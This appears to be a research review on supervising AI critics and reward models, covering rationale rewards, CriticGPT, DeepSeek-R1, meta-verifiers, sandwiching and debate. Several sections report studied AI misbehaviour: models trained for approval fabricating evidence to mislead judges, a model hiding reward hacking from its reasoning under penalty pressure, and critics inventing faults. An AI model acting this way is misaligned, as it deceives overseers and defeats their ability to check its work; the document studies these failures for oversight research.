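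In the drug-trial example, a crowd worker may notice that one of the summaries is badly laid out and that its numbers differ from the report. A doctor would also ask whether the patients resemble her own, and a biostatistician would look for the subgroup tests. Hiring ten more crowd workers would mostly increase confidence in the problems already found, without revealing the subgroup error.

Expert critiques cost far more, but developers may not need many. Buckley and colleagues' results suggest that a few dozen cases can teach a model a panel's scoring standards. But they trained on scores, and nobody has shown that so few examples would teach a model to write critiques like the panel's. With a limited budget, developers could sensibly have experts criticise the answers on which crowd workers and models disagree, since expertise is most likely to change the verdict there.

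An expert's confidence also helps predict whether other experts will agree. In TASTE, agreement with other researchers was 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, and 42% to 46% for the rest. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, which was 53% before it and 49% after. It seems to have helped mainly where researchers ended up sure of their judgment, partly because a discussion can reveal that someone misread the proposal. A developer could ask annotators how sure they are of each reason and penalize a model only for omitting the ones they are confident in. However, annotators who have talked to each other no longer err independently, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Baig and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each researcher with two others who had not taken part in the same discussion.

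What experts should write also depends on where they still outperform models. In EuroExec, experts knew about requirements that the models missed, so a list of those requirements is valuable even if a model can rank answers as consistently as the experts do. In HealthBench, physicians could no longer improve the answers, but their criteria were still useful for grading them. For both kinds of task, experts may use their time better by writing criteria in advance than by critiquing finished answers, because a physician who can't find a fault in an excellent answer may still know what any answer must include.

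Hiring better annotators stops helping once a model finds faults that no available expert would list. Developers may be close to that point on code, where model critics have beaten paid reviewers at finding bugs. In translation, professionals were still clearly ahead of models in 2020, two years after the first claims of human parity, but anyone relying on crowd ratings would have concluded otherwise. Before deciding that a model has surpassed human rationales, a developer should compare it with the best people available, on tasks where the answers can be checked without relying on those people's opinions.

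## Does imitation teach good habits of judgment even when the examples are imperfect?

Suppose again that the annotator in the drug-trial comparison misreads the report and wrongly objects to the dose. Her comment is false, but it has a useful form. It names a figure in the summary, gives the figure she thinks the report contains and explains why the difference matters. A model that learns from her to compare figures this way can check the dose, find that the two figures agree and correct her mistake by dropping the objection.

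The main reason to think imitation can work with imperfect examples is that critiques show a model how to judge, as well as making particular claims. Careful critiques usually cite evidence, compare both answers, make claims that somebody could check, and put the most serious fault first. Mistakes differ from one annotator to another, so training on thousands of critiques should strengthen these shared habits more than any one mistake.

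Annotators also share bad habits, such as never looking at subgroup tests, and training would strengthen those too. A good habit may not be enough by itself, either. The summary's claim about the subgroup probably agrees with the trial report, which lists a significant result for those patients. A model that checks every claim against the report would find nothing wrong with this one unless it also knew that twenty uncorrected tests can produce a significant result by chance. The hope is that imitation teaches the habit of checking and that pretraining has already taught the statistics.

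### How reasons get worse and recover

The best evidence comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues, who trained the same model with and without the rationale reward. The two versions learned to pick the right answer almost equally well during training. But without the rationale reward, the model's score for matching human reasons fell steadily and ended about 24% below the other version's.

Wang, Liu and colleagues sorted reasons into three kinds. An evidence-grounded reason points to something specific, such as "the second summary says twelve months, but the trial lasted six". A criterion-grounded reason names a standard without locating the problem, such as "the second summary is inaccurate". A generic or style reason could apply to almost anything, such as "the first summary is more detailed". Most of the model's reasons were evidence-grounded before training. Outcome supervision shifted them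 towards the two vaguer kinds, while the rationale reward raised the evidence-grounded share to 98.7%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, label which of seven flaws each reason had. The examples here apply their definitions of those flaws to the drug-trial summaries.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Style only | "The first summary has clearer headings." |
| Generic correctness | "The first summary is more accurate." |
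| Generic relevance | "The first summary is more relevant." |
| One-sided praise | "The first summary describes the side effects well." |
| Unfalsifiable | "The first summary feels more trustworthy." |
| Non sequitur | "The second summary is shorter, so its dose must be wrong." |
| Contradiction | Calling the second summary complete after listing what it omits |

One-sided praise changed the most. It made up 17.76% of reasons before training, 61.97% after outcome supervision and 0.05% after training with the rationale reward. Reasons about style alone also became much more common under outcome supervision, but stayed close to their original level with the rationale reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the outcome-trained model often picks a winner first and then praises it.

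In one of their cases, two answers list fighting moves for a video-game character. The annotators listed three faults in the second answer: it misnames the setting, formats its lists inconsistently and omits a section on unique abilities. Before training, the model found only the missing section. After outcome supervision it got credit for none of the three, and after training with the rationale reward it found them all. It also reported two spelling mistakes that the annotators hadn't listed. These were easy to spot, but they show that a model trained to match human reasons can still report faults that people didn't list.

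The figures for one-sided praise need some caution because DeepSeek-R1 labeled the reasons, and Wang, Liu and colleagues report no human check of its labels. The label also covers only praise. "The second answer contains a typo" ignores the first answer but doesn't count as one-sided praise, so the near disappearance of this flaw doesn't mean that the model always compared both answers.

### Did these habits come from people?

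The annotators did praise answers. In the case about Margaret Thatcher and hypnosis, one commended an answer for its accurate facts about Geoffrey Howe's career. But GPT-5 left praise and vague remarks out of the human lists, the matching model was told to give no credit for vague complaints, and the reward model was prompted to give specific reasons. Reasons that only praised one answer had little chance of matching anything, so their near disappearance is roughly what we should expect from these rules.

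The outcome-trained model's score in the video-game case may partly reflect the same rules. One of its reasons was that the first answer included all the required sections. This is close to the point that the second answer lacked one, but it earned no credit, presumably because it was stated as a strength of the first answer and not as a fault in the second.

Some of the good habits therefore came from the researchers' instructions. A developer who only wants better critiques may not care, but this weakens the case that human examples taught the habits. Researchers could test that case by rewarding a model for correct verdicts and for specific, comparative reasons, without giving it any human lists. If it judged new answers as well as the model trained on human lists, the annotators' particular points would have added little. If it did clearly worse, the content of the lists would matter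 as well as their form.

The rationale reward also does little to teach a model to rank faults by importance, because the order of the matching reasons doesn't affect it. A model that gives exactly the four faults the annotator listed scores 1.00 whether the wrong dose comes first or last.

### How far the habits travel

Wang, Liu and colleagues measured rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 and on creative-writing comparisons that other annotators had judged.

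| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Outcome supervision | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| With rationale reward | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Compared with no training, the rationale reward raised consistency by 12.1 points on HelpSteer3 but by only 1.4 points on creative writing. The creative writing test had 207 cases, so the smaller gain could easily be chance.

The rationale reward's advantage over outcome supervision is more encouraging. It was 16.1 points on HelpSteer3 and 8.5 on creative writing, so about half of it carried over. Outcome supervision made the model's reasons worse on both kinds of comparison, and the rationale reward prevented this even on creative writing, which it hadn't covered. One would expect this if the habit of checking carried over but knowledge of what the annotators cared about did not.

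The creative-writing test may also understate how much carried over, because its human lists can include praise. In one published example, two of the three points praise an answer about colour vision for its clear structure and scientific rigour. A model that has learned to list only faults would miss both points, even if it read the answers carefully. A fairer test would prepare both sets of human lists by the same rules.

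Li and colleagues provide a second test. They trained two small models with the rationale reward and measured the accuracy of their verdicts on several subjects. Compared with no training, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 8.0 points for Qwen and 9.5 for Gemma. On LitBench, which covers creative writing, it rose by 0.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.2 for Gemma. On another writing benchmark, it rose by 1.0 points for Qwen and 2.0 for Gemma. But outcome supervision produced the same pattern, so judging writing may simply be harder to learn.

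The LitBench results give some support to the habits argument. Models trained with the rationale reward did about as well as the outcome-trained models, even though only the latter had learned from a dataset devoted to creative writing and they had five times as much data overall. Qwen scored 63.5% with the rationale reward and 63.3% with outcome supervision, and Gemma scored 65.8% and 66.7%, respectively.

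The benefit did not carry over to the language models that Li and colleagues trained with these judges. On creative writing, the model trained with the rationale-reward judge scored 18.9%, while the model trained with the outcome-trained judge scored 19.2%. Wang, Liu and colleagues had found a seven-point gain in a similar comparison with larger models. Perhaps a model needs a certain level of ability before careful reasons improve its judgment, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

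A model can also lose good habits when only part of its training rewards them. When EnGRICH rewarded critiques on all its training data, 17% of the model's correct verdicts came with critiques that matched human ones poorly. The share was 22% when it rewarded critiques only on the fifth of the data that had human critiques, even though the test comparisons came from the same source as that fifth. Rewarding only verdicts on the rest of the data seems to have undone some of what the model learned from the human critiques.

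### Full feedback or scores alone

A habit of judgment should also hold up when a model starts to produce answers unlike the ones its grader learned from. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B to write stories of about 1,000 words, with a second copy of the model as the grader. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert. It wrote a detailed assessment of each story in a sample and scored it out of 100.

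Ye and Benton trained one grader to reproduce the expert's full assessments and another to predict only the expert's scores, using the same amount of data for each. They then used each grader to train the story writer, and periodically updated the grader with new expert feedback. The main danger in this setup is over-optimisation, in which the grader's scores keep rising while the expert's opinion of the stories falls.

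With the scores-only grader, over-optimisation began within 200 training steps of every update. Each update made the grader agree with the expert again, but the two soon diverged as the stories changed. The grader trained on full assessments was much more robust, although Ye and Benton updated it only every 800 steps. It recovered the whole performance gap, meaning that the story writer improved as much as it would have if the expert had scored every story. An untrained grader using the expert's prompt recovered only 8% of the gap.

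The expert's written comments seem to have contained most of what the grader needed. Ye and Benton trained another version of the grader on assessments it wrote itself after reading those comments, without seeing the expert's score. This version recovered about 80% of the gap, as did a grader trained on the same number of the expert's complete assessments. The model apparently learned equally well from the expert's own text and from its own rewording of the expert's comments.

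Stating the expert's standards as rules was less effective than training the grader on full assessments. Ye and Benton had the expert model write scoring guides from ten examples and added them to the grader's prompt. This recovered at most 35% of the gap, and revising the guides helped little. The training, however, took thousands of assessments, partly because it initially reduced the grader's agreement with the expert. Any habits of judgment the graders learned from it therefore required many examples.

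This is good evidence that written reasons can make a grader more robust, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons themselves. The grader trained on full assessments wrote an assessment before giving a score, while the scores-only grader gave only a score. The advantage might therefore come from writing any assessment, not from learning the reasons in the training examples. Separating these effects would require a grader that wrote its own assessments and was rewarded only for matching the expert's score, which would be outcome supervision. Ye and Benton also report the scores-only test for just one model and ran each method only once or twice.

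More importantly, the expert, Opus, was much stronger than the models that learned from it, so its assessments probably contained little that the grader should have ignored. Its scores also decided which stories were better, so a story would have received no credit for a merit that Opus missed. The experiment shows how a weaker grader can learn from a better judge, but it didn't test what happens when the judge knows less than the model.

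### Learning the manner without the ability

Even when the teacher is stronger, a model may learn mainly to copy the appearance of good work. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the imitations as competitive with ChatGPT. But on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well, the imitations closed little or none of the gap in ability between the original open models and ChatGPT. They learned ChatGPT's confident, orderly style but not its factual accuracy.

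Later work showed that imitation can teach more than style. Microsoft's *Orca* (2023) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, and more than doubled the score of an earlier imitation model of the same size on hard reasoning tasks. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition after training on a stronger model's worked solutions. The same base model reached only 47.0% when trained with reinforcement learning instead. Worked examples seem to teach much more than finished answers, which favours training on critiques over training on verdicts. But in both cases the teacher was more capable than the student, and DeepSeek also removed wrong solutions before training. An annotator whom the model outperforms can't be a more capable teacher, and often can't tell which solutions to remove.

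A reward model could learn to sound like a careful reviewer in the same way. In one case from Wang, Liu and colleagues, a user asks how to stop futurize, a tool that converts old Python code, from adding certain imports, and two answers recommend different options. The outcome-trained model wrongly praised the first answer for using the correct option. The model with the rationale reward did better by criticising both answers, but it said the first option disables a different kind of import, while the annotators' list calls that option incorrect or nonexistent. The model still got credit for a match, but if the option doesn't exist, it invented a technical detail to support a sound complaint.

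The grader couldn't have caught such an invention, because it compares the two lists of reasons without access to the answers. An invented fault will rarely match a reason in the other list, but a false detail attached to a real fault may go unpenalized.

### When training changes what a model discloses

A model's written reasons can also improve while its way of deciding stays the same. A recent accident at Google shows how this might happen. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa explain that a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

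Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of hacking are proportional to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would have been 126 by the end. The number the model didn't openly discuss would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did discuss would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

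In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the change in wording. That comparison doesn't show whether the pressure also caused the rise in hacking. The run was small and separate from any production model. Cheng adds that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so other models might respond less strongly.

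Rationale supervision puts a similar pressure on a reward model. When an outcome-trained model writes that an answer is "more detailed", its rationale may reveal the cue it used. The rationale reward gives it no credit for citing that cue, so it might learn to stop mentioning length while still preferring longer answers.

The two cases differ, though, because Google's model could avoid the penalty by leaving something out, whereas a reward model has to name particular faults to earn a match, which it can rarely do without reading the answers closely. The JudgeBench gains also suggest that the rationale reward improved verdicts as well as wording. Still, a model can find the right faults and ignore them in its verdict. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, their model learned to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

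A developer could test whether a reward model uses its critiques by editing the answers it judges. If its critique gives the dose as the main reason for rejecting the second drug-trial summary, correcting the dose should make the model rate that summary higher, but adding two paragraphs of harmless padding should not. A model that responded to the padding and not to the corrected dose would have learned to write a good critique without using it.

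### Which habits can a non-expert check?

The seven flaw labels measure whether a critique has the form of a careful judgment, but none of them covers false claims. Suppose a reward model writes that the first summary correctly reports 300 patients while the second reports 400, and both figures are invented. This reason could avoid all seven labels because it is specific, compares both answers and could be proved wrong.

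| Habit | What someone needs to check it |
|---|---|
| Cites a particular passage | The two answers |
| Compares both answers on the same point | The two answers |
| Makes a claim that evidence could disprove | Some care in reading |
| Avoids contradicting itself or its verdict | The whole critique |
| Names a real fault | The source, and sometimes expertise |
| Puts the most serious fault first | Knowledge of what each fault could lead to |
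| Omits no important fault | Knowledge of faults the critique doesn't mention |

An annotator can teach a model to cite passages and compare answers even if she often misjudges the subject. A developer can check for those habits in answers the annotator wouldn't understand, and a simple program can check whether a quoted passage exists. The argument for imitation is strongest for such habits, but human critiques are also easiest to replace there.

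An annotator can't reliably teach a model to rank faults that she doesn't understand. If most annotators have never heard of multiple comparisons, a model trained on their critiques learns to rank a wrong trial length as a more serious fault than a subgroup analysis that doesn't correct for multiple comparisons. Better evidence and clearer comparisons in the critiques wouldn't fix this, because every statement in them could be true.

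Good habits can help people check whether a fault that a model reports is real. "The subgroup claim is unreliable" gives a non-expert nothing to check. If the model instead cites the page that lists the tests and shows the arithmetic, even people who missed the error can confirm it more easily. The model can learn this habit from those same people's examples.

The same habit can make a false critique more convincing. Specific figures and page references look like evidence to someone who doesn't check them, just as ChatGPT's style impressed the crowd workers who rated its imitators. An annotator who opens the report would quickly catch an invented page number, but she would have much more trouble catching a plausible but mistaken statistical argument with a real page reference.

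## What changes when critiques are judged by their results instead of copied?

Developers can also let a model write its own critique and reward it for what the critique achieves. In the drug-trial comparison, the annotator would read the model's critique alongside the trial report and reward the model if the critique showed her real faults, instead of writing a list for the model to match. She missed the subgroup error, but if the critique points her to the twenty tests and she confirms them, the model gets credit for finding the error. Where a question has a known answer, developers can leave the annotator out and reward the model for being right.

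### From copying critiques to rating them

OpenAI first tried training models to copy human critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to reproduce critiques that people had written of short summaries, then showed the best model's critiques to reviewers from the same pool of people. Reviewers found about 50% more faults when they saw up to eight of these critiques. When a summary's writer had deliberately hidden a flaw, reviewers found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The help didn't seem to make reviewers accept more bad criticisms, since the summary writers judged 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones.

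A model trained purely by imitation helped the people it imitated review better, even though its critiques were less helpful on average than theirs. This didn't require any knowledge the reviewers lacked, because the texts were long, the reviewers read only as much as they thought necessary, and eight attempts by a model will often include something a person skipped. However, Saunders and colleagues doubted that their model would write critiques that none of their annotators would have written, partly because they had trained it only on examples.

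McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had people rate critiques instead. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model that reviewed code written by ChatGPT. They trained it as follows:

1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug, checks that an existing critic sometimes misses it, and describes it as if she had caught it in a review.
2. The same contractor ranks three critiques written by models, along with her own description of the bug.
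3. A reward model learns to predict these rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

When the critic is used, a search over 28 candidate critiques picks one with a high score and a chosen level of detail.

The contractor knows where the bug is because she put it there, so she is a reliable overseer for that bug even if she would never have found it in someone else's code. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to go by. But contractors can only insert the kinds of bug they know about, so one who has never heard of multiple comparisons can't plant a subgroup error.

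Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, and more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. The critic also caught many more of the inserted bugs than did the paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers fell behind mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular software libraries or the bugs were hard. They also expect that some people could still have beaten the critic.

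The 63% comes from bugs that an earlier reviewer had already caught, so it is weak evidence about bugs that people usually miss. McAleese and colleagues got better evidence about missed errors by running the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, a second person read its critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers working without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two groups of answers aren't quite comparable, since the critic had picked out the first group, but picking out suspect answers is part of a critic's job.

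CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Contractors who started from its comments wrote reviews about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer nonexistent bugs, but still more than people reported when working alone. They often deleted its comments and less often added new ones. They therefore contributed mainly by checking faults the model had found, as one would expect if people can recognise more faults than they can find.

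McAleese and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that better reviews lead to better language models, because training a language model on assisted and unassisted reviews would have cost too much. They note that a critic could remove some human biases from the data while adding consistent biases of its own.

### Faults that a model detects but doesn't report

A critic can only help with the faults it mentions. Saunders and colleagues tested whether models can judge an answer's quality better than their critiques show. A model wrote two answers to the same question. The researchers either chose the one the model rated less likely to contain a flaw, or had the model criticise both and chose the one with the less serious valid criticism. If the ratings lead to better choices than the critiques do, the critiques leave out information about the answers' quality.

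The estimate did better on summaries and a type of logic puzzle, while the critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, but the gap between their estimates and critiques didn't shrink.

This doesn't prove that the models left out faults they could have named. For example, a model may give an answer a lower score because it resembles the work of a careless writer, without having found anything wrong. People also checked the critiques, so the critique method had some help that the estimate didn't.

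Still, the result is relevant to what a critic's reward should encourage. If a model trained to match an annotator's reasons can partly detect that the subgroup claim is unreliable, it has little incentive to work out why and write that down. Rewarding useful critiques provides that incentive, as long as the annotator can confirm the point.

### When approval rewards persuasion

A critique that persuades the annotator earns the same reward whether or not it is true. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this problem on answers. They trained small language models for human approval and had people judge the models' answers on two tasks with known correct answers.

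In one task, the model answered a question about a long text and argued for its answer, and judges had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and judges had ten minutes to examine it and run their own tests. For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a reward based on people's judgments of similar arguments and another with a reward based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

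| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | Wrong outputs accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The trained models made up more convincing evidence, quoted selectively from the text and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more varied tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard.

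When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. So the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. The size of the effect probably depends on the setting. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, the texts were about 5,000 tokens long, and a specialist with an afternoon to check the work would be harder to fool than someone with three minutes.

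A critic rewarded for approval could learn similar habits. Rationale supervision has an advantage here because the annotator writes her reasons before the model writes its critique, so the critique cannot influence them. CriticGPT's inserted bugs give some of the same protection, because the contractor knows about one real fault before she reads any critiques. She has to judge every other reported fault herself. Debate, an adversarial form of critique, is one attempt to help her do so.

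### What DeepSeek-R1 says about human reasoning

Persuasive reasoning can't change the result of a program that compares a number with the correct answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train a reasoning model without showing it human reasoning first. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they did this because they hypothesized that reasoning patterns defined by people may limit what a model explores. Silver and Sutton similarly argue that human judgment puts a ceiling on what a model can learn.

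Training rewarded the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It learned to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches without being given examples of these habits.

This is strong evidence that a model can learn to reason well without imitating human solutions during this stage of training, but much weaker evidence that imitation would have limited the model. Human work still influenced R1-Zero, because it started from a language model trained on a great deal of human mathematics and code.

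Guo and colleagues later built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, whose training began with several thousand examples in a more human style. Its scores at different stages may look like a test of the hypothesis.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After the human-style examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (maths) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 65.9% |
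| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |

The fall in the maths scores doesn't show that human reasoning did harm. The model in the middle column had learned from the examples but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, which R1-Zero had completed. Guo and colleagues attribute the weaker reasoning to the small number of examples. More importantly, the examples were R1-Zero's own correct solutions. Annotators had rewritten some of them in a natural, conversational style, and a language model had then rewritten more the same way. The table therefore compares two styles of presenting a machine's reasoning, in models whose training also differed in several other ways.

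The final R1 still scores nine points below R1-Zero on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and slightly above it on AIME. A proper test would train the same model twice on the same problems, once starting from human solutions and once without them.

One smaller experiment does isolate the effect of a human preference. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for keeping to one language. With the reward, the model scored about the same in maths and slightly lower in coding. If this is typical, making a model's reasoning readable slightly reduces its ability, which may be worthwhile when people have to check that reasoning.

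Readability was also the main reason for the human-style examples. Users found first-person reasoning more engaging, though Guo and colleagues warn that it may make people trust the model more than they should. Guo and colleagues also brought back human data because no program can check answers for correctness in writing and open-ended questions. They used learned reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final 1,700 training steps, because longer training made the model more likely to exploit the reward model's errors. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

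### Checking the critic

A simple program can't check a written mathematical proof either, since a proof has no final number to compare. In late 2025 DeepSeek trained a critic for them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had experts score proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The critic reads a proof, lists its faults and predicts the score. At first, a well-formatted critique earned:

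1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

With this reward, the critic could correctly give a bad proof 0 and invent the faults that justified it. This is the weakness of outcome supervision again. Instead of asking experts for lists of faults to match, Shao and colleagues had them rate the critic's own analyses, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The critic's reward became:

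(1 − |predicted score − expert's score|) × quality of the critique

Suppose an expert gives a proof 0 because of a gap in its third step. Two critiques also give it 0, but one cites a nonexistent error in the first step, while the other identifies a real, fatal error in the fifth step that the expert missed. A score for matching the expert's critique would treat both alike, because neither mentions the third step. The meta-verifier should give the first critique little or no reward and the second full reward.

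The critiques' average quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced both the quality ratings and the reward, so the critic may partly have learned to write what the meta-verifier rates highly.

The check also allowed new proofs to be labelled without people. The critic analyses each proof many times, and several runs of the meta-verifier vote on any fault it reports. If the votes uphold enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a real fault, it gets a score of 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

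Running a weak critic many times can make it thorough. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding a subtle error, eight analyses find it 57% of the time and 64 find it 99.9% of the time. But if the critic can't detect that kind of error at all, 64 analyses are no better than one and the flawed proof gets a perfect score.

Shao and colleagues then used the critic to train a model that writes proofs and assesses them. The proof counts for 0.76 of the reward and the assessment for 0.24. If the model writes a worthless proof, it gets nothing for rating the proof perfect but 0.24 for correctly explaining why it fails. Before this training, the model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the critic easily found flaws. Given a lot of computation, the trained model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out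 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the critic's assessments.

In this method, people no longer identify the faults themselves, but they still decide which reported faults are real, and the meta-verifier learns from those decisions. If experts reject a valid objection because they don't understand it, the meta-verifier will learn to reject similar ones. This should be rare with proofs, since each step either follows from earlier ones or doesn't, and a specialist with enough time can usually tell which. A critique of the drug-trial summaries would be harder to rate. An annotator can check the dose in the report, but she may need a statistician for the subgroup error, and two doctors could reasonably disagree about which omission matters most.

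### Using what people do know

People who can't judge a whole answer may still be able to judge parts of it. In a sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues let participants question an unreliable AI model however they liked before answering.

| Task | Participants alone | Best result from the model alone | Participants with the model | Published estimate for experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised exam questions | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% | 90.0% |
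| Questions on long stories, five-minute limit | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 93.5% |

Participants working with the model did better than either did alone, so they must have been correcting some of its mistakes. They didn't need to know the subject to do this. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On the exam questions, some asked about each option separately and restarted the conversation in between, so that the model wouldn't just produce arguments for its earlier answer. On the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up.

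The participants were much worse at knowing when they had succeeded. Bowman and colleagues combined their answers into a vote weighted by confidence. When the vote's confidence reached 99%, the maximum on the scale, it was right on 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the story questions. Some participants had accepted false claims that sounded plausible. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer of a stronger model could not, but this probably didn't help them much, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work.

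Specialists can contribute even when the right answer lies outside their field. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's symptoms don't come from the heart without knowing which of four other conditions is responsible. Partitioned human supervision collects judgments of this kind, in which each specialist only rules answers out. Such judgments are enough to estimate a model's accuracy. Suppose each question has K possible answers, one of them correct, and a specialist rules out one wrong answer picked at random. A model that is wrong will have chosen that particular answer one time in K − 1, so:

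accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × (share of questions on which the model chose the ruled-out answer)

If there are five possible diagnoses and the model chooses the one specialists ruled out in 10% of cases, its accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.10, or 60%. This estimate doesn't require anyone to know the correct diagnosis, but in this example it takes six times as many judgments to be as reliable as an estimate from correct labels. The specialists must also choose at random which wrong diagnosis to rule out. If they prefer to rule out absurd diagnoses that the model would never choose, it might choose the ruled-out one in only 5% of cases and appear to be 80% accurate.

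The same judgments could be used to train a model by rewarding it whenever it avoids the ruled-out answer. With five options, a wrong answer would still be rewarded three times in four, but a correct one would be rewarded every time, so training would slowly favour correct answers.

Specialists could strike out the false points in a model's critique that fall within their own fields. A doctor could check the claims about the dose and side effects, and a statistician could check the claims about subgroups. Neither would need to write a complete critique or decide which summary is better, and the model could keep valid points that neither had thought of. The physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria were in a similar position. These checks would not catch faults that the critique didn't mention.

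To measure how many faults a critic leaves out, developers need answers with known errors. Contractors inserted bugs into code for CriticGPT, and writers hid flaws in their summaries for Saunders and colleagues. FindTheFlaws collects answers in which experts have marked the errors. Developers can count how many of the known errors a critic finds, then test whether its critiques help non-experts judge the answers more accurately. The critic's other points may still be right, because an expert may have missed an error. Somebody has to check those points one by one, ideally without knowing whether a person or a model raised them.

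## Can debate help a judge who knows less than the debaters?

A judge who can't tell a real fault from a plausible invention will find it hard to check a critic's points one by one. Debate adds a second model that gains by exposing the first one's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems, with a reward for whichever model convinces the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) describes the hope that both debaters will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

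In the drug-trial comparison, one model might argue that the subgroup claim is unreliable because the researchers tested twenty subgroups without correcting for the number of tests. The other replies that the researchers singled out this subgroup before the trial began. The first then points to the trial's published plan, which lists all twenty and singles out none. The annotator never thought of subgroup tests, but she can open the plan and see which model is right about it. Debate needs her to recognise a good reason that she would have had to supply herself under rationale supervision.

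A debate can also narrow a large question to a small one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model writes a long change to a program, and the other objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to a single step inside that function, then to what a software library does at that step, and finally to which version of the library the company runs. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the change.

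In most experiments that compare debate with consultancy, the unopposed consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a win for debate may then mean only that hearing both sides is better than often hearing just the wrong one. When they instead let the consultant, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, choose which answer to defend on school maths problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed everything it said would have scored very well without overseeing anything.

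### Debates about a text the judge can't see

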